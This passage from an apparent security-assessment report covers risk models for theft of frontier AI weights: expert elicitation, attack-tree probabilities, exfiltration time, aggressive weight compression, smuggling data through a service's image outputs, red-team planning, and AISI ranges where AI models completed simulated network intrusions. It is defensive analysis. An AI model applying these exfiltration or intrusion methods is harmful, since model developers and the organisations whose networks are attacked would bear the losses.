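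SaferAI had tried the fifth step on its own nine months earlier. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single parameter, the chance that a crime group that has got into a large company by targeted phishing then succeeds in creating and installing malware. Forecasters in another study had put this chance without AI at 25 per cent.

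The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts looked at five puzzles, with solve times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They thought the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

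Seven experts finished the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The wide range at the top comes mostly from a split between two discussion groups. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in one group ended at 55 or 60 per cent and two in the other at 33, so the average of 48 per cent represents neither group's view. The first group reasoned that many crime groups have little technical skill, so a capable AI model would help them a lot. The second group thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles.

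Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't have settled the disagreement between the groups, which was about what solving a puzzle implies for a real attack. The participants also had to ask how strong the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had. Some felt pushed to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. An assessor could avoid that by shuffling them.

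### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies all six steps to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from email fraud by an OC1 amateur to espionage by an OC5 state, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. SaferAI took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, or objectives, such as getting initial access, moving between machines, and sending data out, along with techniques for achieving each one. For each scenario, SaferAI kept only the tactics the attack needed to succeed and treated each as either achieved or not.

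SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its Delphi study, and nine took part. The study covered one scenario, ransomware against small companies by an OC3 group. The scenario had ten parameters with five benchmark tasks each, so the researchers asked each expert for 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. They ran two rounds, with a discussion in between. To save time, they didn't ask about probabilities that were already at least 85 per cent without AI. Such a probability can't rise by more than a factor of 1.18, so skipping it loses little accuracy.

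A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios by answering as five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The ransomware scenario was estimated by both the model and human experts, so the two sets of figures can be compared. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. The gap grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' figures was in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's.

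The agreement on probabilities is encouraging for estimating individual steps with little effort, but it came from only one scenario. The totals for the other eight depend heavily on the quantities, which the language model may well have underestimated.

Human experts might be expected to give wider ranges when their best guesses are further from everyone else's. SaferAI scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement), and the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8. A low score may indicate either overconfidence or good private information. One participant's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

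### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. The expected harm rose most for email fraud by amateurs, because AI can write personal messages and gather information about targets. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI model that could do every task in the two benchmarks SaferAI used, one of which was BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. The extra harm came from different terms of the formula in different scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

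Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large companies. Access to an optional tool is unlikely to make a state's best spies less effective, so the fall seems to be partly an artefact. The language model predicted that AI would cause some friction in these operations, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. A change in a range's shape can change expected harm even when the most likely value stays the same. In the invented damage example above, reducing the upper limit from $12 million to $2 million cuts the mean from $2.75 million to about $1.1 million, while the most likely value remains $1 million.

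SaferAI recommends against using the exact figures for decisions, and says they are more useful for comparisons and for setting priorities. Its list of limits is long and candid:

- Attackers in the models have full access to the AI system, as if its safeguards didn't exist.
- The models leave out any improvement in defences in response to AI.
- The number of attackers doesn't rise when attacks become more likely to succeed.
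- The ranges express uncertainty about average harm, so they probably understate rare disasters.
- The method favours familiar kinds of attack over ones that only AI would make possible.

The first two push the estimates up and the next three probably push them down, but nobody knows by how much. The comparisons are also less reliable than they look, because ranking two scenarios requires the errors in both to be similar, and the espionage result suggests that they aren't.

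An advantage of the models is that people can check some of their predictions. One model predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can complete every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the firms that track such attacks to be able to see this rise. If AI reaches that level and attacks per group don't rise, the model is wrong.

### Adapting the method to weight theft

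The most useful part of SaferAI's method for a developer is its comparison of attackers with and without AI. A developer can similarly compare its systems with and without a proposed control. The attacker, the steps and the experts stay the same, so some errors affect both estimates and partly cancel. A claim that the control halves the success rate of an OC3 group with a stolen account is therefore easier to defend than either success rate on its own, as long as the group can't switch to a better route.

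An assessor can also adopt the rule about high baselines and spend the experts' time on steps the attacker often fails. The AI part of the method is also useful because a developer will want to know how much a new model helps the people trying to steal it.

The first two terms of the formula don't transfer, because they depend on a count of attempted thefts that a developer doesn't have. The fourth term is nearly as hard to estimate, because nobody knows what a stolen frontier model would cost the world in dollars. SaferAI's espionage scenario is the closest of the nine to weight theft by a state, but it relies on the language model's estimates and gave one of the two odd results.

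SaferAI rejected attack trees because it was modelling thousands of different victims, and no single network could represent them all. A developer has one network and knows what is in it, so it can improve on SaferAI's approach by assigning probabilities to its own attack tree instead of to 14 general tactics.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

The easiest mistake in such a tree is to multiply success rates that depend on each other. Here is an example with invented numbers. A thief has to (1) take over an employee's account, (2) gain permission to read the weights and (3) send them out without anyone stopping the transfer. Across all attackers, the success rates for the three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. If the steps are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is:

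0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 per cent

Over four attempts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

Now suppose that half the attackers are capable and the other half fail at every step. The capable ones always pass the first step, pass the second 80 per cent of the time and pass the third half the time. The overall rates are unchanged, since half of 1 is 0.5, half of 0.8 is 0.4 and half of 0.5 is 0.25. But the chance that an attempt succeeds is now:

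0.5 × (1 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 20 per cent

| | One attempt | Four attempts by different attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps independent | 5% | 19% |
| Half the attackers capable, half not | 20% | 59% |

The first calculation is wrong because it filters out the weak attackers three times. Anyone who has passed the first step must be capable, so the 0.4 and 0.25 no longer describe the attackers who are left.

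The remedy is to ask for the probability of each step given success in all the earlier ones. Half of all attackers pass step 1, 80 per cent of those pass step 2, and half of those pass step 3, which gives 20 per cent again. SaferAI's formula takes this form, but its experts had to consider only the step immediately before. That is enough if nobody can complete a step without having completed all the earlier ones. It can fail if, say, a thief can get permission to read the weights without taking over an account. Even when asked the right question, an expert may answer with the overall rate, because incident reports tend to give that rate. As another remedy, Murray and colleagues suggest adding the shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to the model as a separate item.

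Dependence can also make a simple calculation too high. The 59 per cent assumes four different attackers. If one attacker makes all four attempts, the chance of a theft is only:

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 44 per cent

Treating routes that share a step as independent causes a similar error. Suppose a thief has a 0.4 probability of reaching the weights through the main store and a 0.5 probability of reaching them through a forgotten backup. Either way, the files have to pass the same network control, which fails a quarter of the time. If the routes were independent, the probability of theft would be about 21 per cent. But the control stops both routes when it works, so the correct figure is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 17.5 per cent.

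The 20 per cent figure relies on an unstated guess that half the attackers are capable. If only a tenth were, the same defences would give 4 per cent. A developer should report the chance of success for each kind of attacker, here 40 per cent for a capable one and nil for the rest, because those figures describe the defences and don't depend on the mix of attackers.

### Counting copies and people

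A developer can obtain some of the most useful numbers in an assessment without guessing anyone's intentions. It can count the copies of its weights and the people who can access them, and repeat the count the next year.

The count should include everyone who could obtain a readable copy of the weights alone. In a hypothetical company, 60 researchers can read the weights directly, 15 administrators could give themselves permission, and five managers hold emergency access. Eight people appear in two of these groups, so the total is 72. A second count, of the pairs of people who could obtain a copy together, shows how much protection a two-person rule provides.

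Counting the accounts that can copy the weights is useful even if the assessor does not know how often accounts are stolen. Suppose a developer reduces that number from 300 to 20. If each account has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least one falls from 95 per cent to 18 per cent. A different rate would change both probabilities, but the expected number of stolen accounts would still fall to a fifteenth of what it was.

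Cutting the number of people with access from 300 to 20 reduces the risk fifteenfold only if the chance of compromise per account stays the same. That is probably true of bulk phishing, because the sender doesn't know who has access. An attacker who wants the weights would find out who the 20 are and concentrate on them. The cut still helps, since 20 people are easier to protect than 300, but the developer shouldn't claim a fifteenfold reduction in risk from states.

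The developer should count the copies under each set of controls and give the age of the oldest copy that nobody is using. The total number of copies is a poor measure of risk on its own, because ten copies behind one set of controls may add hardly any risk.

### Transfer time

For a theft over the network, the size of the weights sets a minimum time:

Transfer time = size of the file ÷ permitted outflow

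If the network limits outbound traffic to one megabyte a second, transferring two terabytes takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. The calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so this is one of the few figures that hold for both OC1 and OC5. It doesn't apply to an attacker who can switch off the limit or who carries a drive out of the building.

The outflow in the formula is the combined rate of all the channels the thief could use at once. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each allow one megabyte a second, a thief with access to all of them can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 2.3 days. A developer that adds data centres may therefore weaken this defence even if it leaves each centre's limit unchanged.

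A transfer time is mainly useful when compared with how long the developer's staff take to notice and stop a transfer. If they need five days, a 23-day transfer leaves them ample time, but a 2.3-day transfer would finish well before they could stop it. The developer can also use the formula to find the outflow limit it needs. For a two-terabyte transfer to take more than five days, total outflow has to stay below about 4.6 megabytes a second.

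The size in the formula is the amount of data the thief sends, and a thief can compress the file first. Tenfold compression turns two terabytes into 200 gigabytes and cuts the transfer time from 23 days to 2.3. To make the transfer take five days, the rate limit then has to be 0.46 megabytes a second instead of 4.6.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

Companies already compress models by a factor of two to four to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress them further, because the stolen file doesn't have to run efficiently and additional training can later recover some of the lost performance. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much further on two small open Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and each normally takes 16 bits of storage.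 The researchers tested the retrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25. The last column of the table applies each compression ratio to the two-terabyte example.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score | Two terabytes at 1 MB a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1.5 billion parameters** | 16 | None | 56.5 | 23 days |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 2.9 days |
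| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 1.7 days |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 0.8 days |
| **7 billion parameters** | 16 | None | 70.5 | 23 days |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 4.4 days |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 3.3 days |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 2.2 days |

The result at 1.15 bits is 14-fold compression with some loss of performance, although Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold compression without loss. The exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, which is a more sensitive test.

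The larger model lost more performance. At 11-fold compression it scored 48.5, below the uncompressed smaller model, which a thief could download for free. But the researchers gave the larger model only a twentieth as much repair training, so the table doesn't show that large models compress badly. Other measurements in the paper suggest the opposite. A model with 70 billion parameters stayed numerically close to the original at 160-fold compression, but this is weak evidence that it would still work, and the researchers didn't fully test what it could still do.

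Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and nobody has published the same test on one. Tenfold compression is a reasonable planning figure, but an assessor should also calculate the transfer time for 30-fold and 100-fold. The developer could replace these guesses by compressing its own model and testing the result. It should measure compression relative to the file it stores. If the two terabytes on its servers are already compressed to 4 bits per parameter, 14-fold compression from 16 bits shrinks that file only 3.5-fold.

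A longer transfer also gives the defenders more time to catch the thief. If they have the same chance *p* of noticing the transfer each day, Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed in *T* days as (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 5 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, a 23-day transfer goes unnoticed 31 per cent of the time and a 2.3-day transfer 89 per cent. A constant *p* is a crude assumption, since a thief can send data more slowly to attract less attention. Compressing the weights also takes computation on the compromised servers, which the defenders can also look for.

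The paper's estimates for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters show that the amount of data a service sends out can affect the speed of a theft more than compression does. The estimates are for a case where a thief can take data out only by hiding it in the service's answers to 200,000 accounts. Stealing the uncompressed weights takes about 6,000 days if the service sends only text, but 118 days if each user also gets one image a day, because images are much larger than text. Adding images speeds up the theft about 50 times, whereas the strongest compression in the estimates speeds it up 32 times. A developer can keep the text-only rate by putting the weights on servers that send out only text, generating images elsewhere, and limiting the traffic between the two.

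Changing the weights themselves has helped less so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, which made it 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. At best, that extends the theft from 2.3 days to about 2.5. They see more promise in forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record which server a copy came from and when. These are easy to add and survived a short run of further training, though the researchers didn't test them against deliberate removal. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak after the weights appear in public, but it doesn't slow the theft. The developer also needs the stolen file to read the mark, and is unlikely to get it if an intelligence service is running the model in private.

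## Testing the scenarios with red teams

A limit on outgoing traffic can give a developer weeks to stop a theft, but only if the limit covers every channel and somebody notices the transfer. An analyst who calculates the transfer time assumes that both conditions hold. A red team, a group authorised to attack a system as an adversary would, can test them by trying to send a large dummy file out of the cluster.

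### Five kinds of test

People use "red teaming" loosely for several exercises that check different assumptions.

| Test | What the testers do | Assumption it checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Penetration test** | Search a named system for flaws they can exploit | A competent attacker wouldn't find a way through this system |
| **Full red team** | Pursue a goal, such as a copy of the weights, by any permitted route and without warning most staff | The defences work together, and somebody notices and responds |
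| **Insider simulation** | Start with an employee's account, laptop and knowledge | One employee can't take the weights alone |
| **Physical test** | Try to enter a building, plant a device or leave with a drive | Locks, guards and searches work in practice |
| **Tabletop exercise** | Talk through an attack with the people who would have to respond | Those people know what to do and have the authority to do it |

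The same defences can pass one test and fail another. In the fictional developer's attack tree, a thief could get the weights from the main store, where every transfer needs a second person's approval, or from a forgotten backup. Penetration testers hired to examine the approval system may find nothing wrong with it, but a full red team would ignore it and take the backup.

A tabletop exercise is the cheapest of the five, and it can cover events that nobody could stage, such as a gang threatening an engineer's family. But it shows only what people believe they would do. If the participants say they would disconnect the cluster within an hour, someone should check whether the night staff have permission to disconnect it and know how.

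### Testing requirements from SL2 to SL4

At SL1, RAND asks only that the developer's own security team look for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited third party must review the system and carry out a penetration test before the developer counts it as secure. The developer also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its security team sends staff fake phishing emails.

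SL3 calls for continuous penetration testing, tests of physical security and a much more demanding red team:

- The team is external and elite, with a record of finding and exploiting flaws and knowledge of how state-backed groups operate.
- It has enough funding to carry out complicated attacks.
- It sees the system's design and code.
- It gets employee credentials, so that it can test insider threats.
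- It can ask for any other access or information that would let it test another part of the system.
- It pays special attention to the interface through which staff use the weights, and to the login system that protects that interface.

Giving the testers the code makes up for their shortage of time. The design basis threat described earlier has ten professionals working for six months, or 60 person-months, while four testers working for three weeks put in about three person-months. The real attackers could spend the extra time working out what the testers learn from the documents on their first day. RAND doesn't give a figure for "substantial funding", so a developer should compare the testers' budget with the $1 million that an OC3 operation can spend.

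SL3 also changes what counts as a failure. If either of its two independent layers of security fails, the developer must treat the whole system as having failed. The testers attack each layer separately, because each should hold even if the other has collapsed. If they only attacked the two layers together, a strong outer layer could stop every attack and leave the inner one untested.

At SL4, the red team needs a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Testers also start at the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. Software inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. This would reveal a connection that opened accidentally after the human testers left.

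### Planning a test

A test should begin with a scenario from the assessment and a result that would disprove the scenario's assumption. For the fictional developer, the testers might try to get a dummy file the size of the weights past the approval system and out of the network. The dummy lets them attempt a complete theft without copying the real weights. The test plan should list everything outside its scope, because the assessment's assumptions about those things remain untested. The list will often include customers' systems, since a developer can't authorise an attack on someone else's network.

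The developer must next choose where the testers start. Starting outside the company tests every step of an attack, but the team may spend nearly all its time getting in and learn little about the inner defences. Starting with a stolen account, which security staff call "assumed compromise", tests the inner defences but doesn't show how hard it is to steal the account. A developer that can afford both tests should run them separately, so that the inner defences are still tested if the outside team can't get in.

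Testers also cannot wait as long as a patient attacker. The training cluster in the earlier example had a serious unpatched software flaw on one day in twenty. If those days fall at random, a five-day test will miss all of them 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Several short tests spread over a year will catch more of these openings, while one long test suits attacks that need preparation. The developer can also give the testers the access such a flaw would provide and see how far they get.

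The rules of engagement state what testers may do, who can stop them, and what happens if they find customers' data or a real intruder. They usually forbid threats to staff and damage to live services, although a real attacker might use either. AI agents need technical barriers as well as written rules, because the Hugging Face break-in began as a test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an incident report on an exercise in which it ran seven AI models on two simulated networks.

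Few people should know about a full red team exercise in advance, because staff who expect an attack will watch for one. Afterwards, the engineers who must fix the flaws need the details. Whoever approves the assessment should hear the main findings directly from the testers, since the security team has an interest in softening them. The full report would help a thief, so it needs the same protection as other sensitive documents.

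Each finding should then change the list of scenarios. Suppose the testers discover that a monitoring tool's account can both read the weights and approve transfers. The attack tree lists using an account that can read the weights and getting a second person's approval as separate steps, but anyone who steals this account can do both. The developer adds the route to the tree, removes the permission, checks other automated accounts for the same problem and has the testers try again. The developer should also record failed attempts, with the date, the testers' starting access and the methods they used, because "the approval system passed" would be too vague to be useful a year later.

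### What a success or a failure proves

One successful red-team attack is enough to prove that a path existed in the system as it stood that day, for an attacker with the same skill and starting access. If the testers succeeded because they had the source code, an outsider without it might fail, but an employee who can read it might succeed.

Failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose testers make ten independent attempts at an attack and all ten fail. If the true success rate were 26 per cent, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty:

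(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ = 0.05

If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, though it may be far lower. The table gives the corresponding upper limits for other numbers of attempts.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

RAND's lowest feasibility score covers success rates up to 20 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an attack belongs there would take 14 failures in a row, and few developers will pay for 14 red team exercises. Statistically, one failed exercise rules out almost nothing. It is useful mostly for what the testers learned about why they failed. For example, if the interface has no command that returns weights, an engineer can confirm that without repeating the attack.

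The table also assumes that the attempts are independent, which ten tries by one team with one set of tools rarely are.

Even 299 failed attacks would be evidence only about attacks like the ones the testers tried. An intelligence service may have a way into the login system that no outsider knows about. The testers can't try it, and repeating the other attacks won't reveal it. Hiring former intelligence officers widens the range of methods tested, but they may not be free to use what they know, and the service may have developed new tools since they left.

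The red team can still test scenarios in which an unknown technique has already worked, for example by starting with administrator access to the login system. If the next layer holds, the developer has evidence that one unknown technique wouldn't be enough, but still doesn't know how likely a state is to have one such technique or two.

### AI models on a simulated company network

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability by running different models on the same cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. A red team instead varies the attack to learn about one company's defences.

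One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps in nine milestones, which include scouting the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

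In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish every step, doing so in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs in May, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

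Ten runs per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Together, the two versions of Mythos Preview finished nine of their twenty runs. If they were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18 per cent of the time by chance. There is better evidence of progress on Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system. The newer version finished 3 of 10 runs there, and no model had completed that range before.

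The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network. The models start with access to the network, which has no defenders or defensive software, and they aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. However, the results may understate what the models can do, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when they were still making progress.

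By the summer, the range was too easy for the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind on this test.

### The hardened range

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted for the attacker. The goal is to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research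 domain's main administrator account.

On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026).

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
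| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The difference between the models' results shows that one attacker's failure is weak evidence about how another would do. A developer that had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen only failures, and with enough runs it could have put a low upper limit on Sol's success rate. That limit wouldn't have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built its own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

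AISI's caveats are substantial. It tested the models without their safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows features, including one that makes stored login secrets harder to steal, because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so they began from assumed compromise, though without any login details. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network as well as attacks that start inside it.

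Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, had found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular also put Astra's success rate in evasion challenges at 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Zero Energy was a poor test of whether an intruder could stay hidden, because no security team was watching.

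The models' goal was a scrambled password, which is tiny, so they never had to move terabytes of data past an outflow limit. The result is therefore evidence about how an attacker might reach model weights, but almost none about getting them out.

### Revising the feasibility scores from 2024

RAND's 2024 scores for weak attackers now look the most doubtful. RAND's OC1 amateur has several days and up to $1,000, and a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy fits easily within both limits. Amateurs still have to get into a network and find a capable model that will attack it. The second obstacle may not last, since Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

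A developer should not convert 12 successes in 12 runs into a feasibility score of 5, because that score covers one attack vector at an average company, whereas the range combined many techniques on a single network where a path turned out to exist. The developer should instead ask its experts to rescore the digital vectors and tell them which AI model the attacker has and whether that model's safeguards work. The ranges give no reason to change the scores for bribery or armed break-ins.

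Even a small change in a score can matter, because RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at each security level. It put a defence in the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the relevant attack. Finding and using an individual zero-day scored 1 for OC1 (amateurs) and 2 for OC2. If AI raises the OC1 score to 2, defences against zero-days would move from SL2 to SL1. Exploiting flaws in machine learning software has the same two scores, so the same increase would also move defences against it to SL1.

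Some of the measures RAND listed in 2024 may also be too slow now. SL3 allows two days to install critical security updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told ordinary organisations to deal with flaws in their internet-connected systems within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A developer could meet the SL3 deadlines and still be days behind that advice.

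## Choosing defences when the probability stays unknown

Tests and expert judgement can give a developer a rough idea of how often a particular attack would succeed, but much less information about who will attack or by which route. The developer still has to decide how to spend its security budget. It can minimise the worst expected loss, look for break-even points, estimate the value of better information, or protect against a stated class of attacker. These methods sometimes lead to different choices, so it helps to compare them all on the same small problem.

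### The two-route example

A developer has two routes to defend, A and B. A theft costs 100 units, where a unit is any fixed sum of money. On an unhardened route, an attacker succeeds half the time. With 7 units to spend, the developer can either fully harden one route, cutting the success rate there to 5 per cent, or partly harden both, cutting it to 15 per cent on each. The figures are invented, and the example assumes for now that exactly one attack will come.

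| Defence | Expected loss if the attacker uses A | Expected loss if the attacker uses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully harden A | 5 | 50 |
| Fully harden B | 50 | 5 |
| Partly harden both | 15 | 15 |

An analyst who is 90 per cent sure that the attacker will use A expects hardening A to lead to a loss of:

(0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 50) = 9.5

That is lower than the loss of 15 from partly hardening both routes, so the analyst hardens A. If the analyst has confidence *q* that the attack will come through route A, hardening A gives an expected loss of 50 − 45*q*. This equals 15 when *q* is 35 ÷ 45, or about 78 per cent. At lower confidence, partly hardening both routes is better.

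The forecast describes what the attacker would do without knowing the defences. If the attacker learns that A is hard and B is open, they move to B and the expected loss is 50. If the chance of this is *s*, the analyst's expected loss is 9.5 + 40.5*s*, which passes 15 when *s* reaches about 14 per cent. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure of the attacker's preference should therefore still defend both routes if there is a one in five chance that a former employee will describe the defences to the attacker.

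### Minimising the worst expected loss

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which replaces the single best guess with an uncertainty set, the range of probabilities consistent with what the developer knows. For each possible defence, the developer finds the highest expected loss anywhere in that range, then chooses the defence for which that loss is lowest.

If the developer knows nothing about the attacker's route, the chance of A could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The worst expected loss is 50 for hardening either route alone and 15 for partly hardening both, so the developer should partly harden both. If it has good reason to think the chance of A is at least 80 per cent, the worst expected loss from hardening A falls to 14, and hardening A is the better choice. If it can only say "at least 70 per cent", that loss is 18.5, and the developer should still partly harden both.

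The result therefore depends heavily on how wide the set is, and the method gives no rule for choosing the width. Too narrow a set makes the result as overconfident as a single forecast, while too wide a set lets a remote possibility determine the budget. But if an attacker can observe the defences and switch routes, the set has to include the possibility that they avoid whatever the developer has hardened.

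Brown and Cox defend the method by arguing that it follows from axioms of rational choice, which give the ordinary expected-value rule when the set contains only one possibility. They add that the calculation is often easier than the ordinary one. The practical argument for the method is that the developer doesn't have to claim knowledge it lacks.

However, defending both routes makes less use of what the developer does know. If the analyst's 90 per cent is right and the attacker can't see the defences, the developer loses an extra 5.5 units on average by defending both. This protects it against a loss of 50, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the attacker is to learn about the defences.

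Hardening one route and keeping the choice secret protects the weights less than defending both routes. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which route to harden and keeps the result secret, the attacker succeeds 27.5 per cent of the time on average, well above the 15 per cent when both are defended. A developer that has defended both routes may benefit from publicity. Brown and Cox suggest that credible information about countermeasures can make an attack seem less worthwhile to the attacker. An attacker who requires at least a 20 per cent chance of success would give up on learning that both routes offer only 15 per cent, but would use route B on learning that only A is hardened.

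### Does worst-case reasoning justify unlimited spending?

A developer planning for the worst case can count the cost of its defences as part of the loss. This is one reply to critics who object that someone can always imagine a worse case, so such a developer will never have spent enough. Suppose the developer can exceed its budget and fully harden both routes for 14 units, or spend 44 to isolate them as well, which cuts the success rate to 1 per cent. The last two columns add the cost of the defence to the expected loss from one attack.

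| Defence | Cost | Success rate on either route | Total if a theft costs 100 | Total if a theft costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 50% | 50 | 500 |
| Both partly hardened | 7 | 15% | 22 | 157 |
| Both fully hardened | 14 | 5% | **19** | 64 |
| Both hardened and isolated | 44 | 1% | 45 | **54** |

If a theft costs 100 units, a developer using worst-case planning spends 14 units on defences. Even though the developer assumes an attack is certain, it declines isolation, which would cost another 30 units and prevent only 4 units of expected loss.

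But if a theft causes a loss of 1,000 units, isolation is worth buying. Anyone can therefore justify the next round of spending by multiplying the assumed loss by ten, and nobody has good evidence about how much harm a stolen frontier model would do. The objection holds unless the developer sets a ceiling on the loss, and explains it, before comparing defences.

Treating an attack as certain can also lead to overspending. If the chance of an attack is really 50 per cent and a theft costs 100, the total cost is 14.5 for partly hardening both routes and 16.5 for fully hardening them. A developer that assumed an attack was certain would therefore have spent 7 units too many on defence.

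### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis works out how large an unknown probability would have to be to change the decision, as in the earlier example of the stolen administrator's account. The 78 per cent above is one such threshold. Here are the thresholds for the chance of an attack, with a theft still costing 100 units:

| Step | Extra cost | Loss avoided if an attack comes | Worth buying if the chance of an attack is above |
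| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partly harden both routes | 7 | 35 | 20% |
| Go on to harden both fully | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Go on to isolate both | 30 | 4 | Never |

Two experts who put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent and 60 per cent can still agree to buy the first step and not the second. A manager who doesn't follow the details of an intrusion can also understand the question "is this more likely than one in five?"

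The method can't help when the experts' estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold. It also usually varies one unknown while holding the others fixed, which can make a decision look safer than it is. Suppose partly hardened routes let attackers through 25 per cent of the time instead of 15. The first step then avoids a loss of 25 units and the second a loss of 20, so the thresholds become 28 and 35 per cent. The two experts still agree on the first step but now disagree about the second. Before relying on a threshold, a developer should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values of every other input.

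The developer should also ask the experts for their estimates before showing them the thresholds. Otherwise, an expert who wants it to buy a particular defence could simply give an estimate above the threshold for that defence.

### What better information is worth

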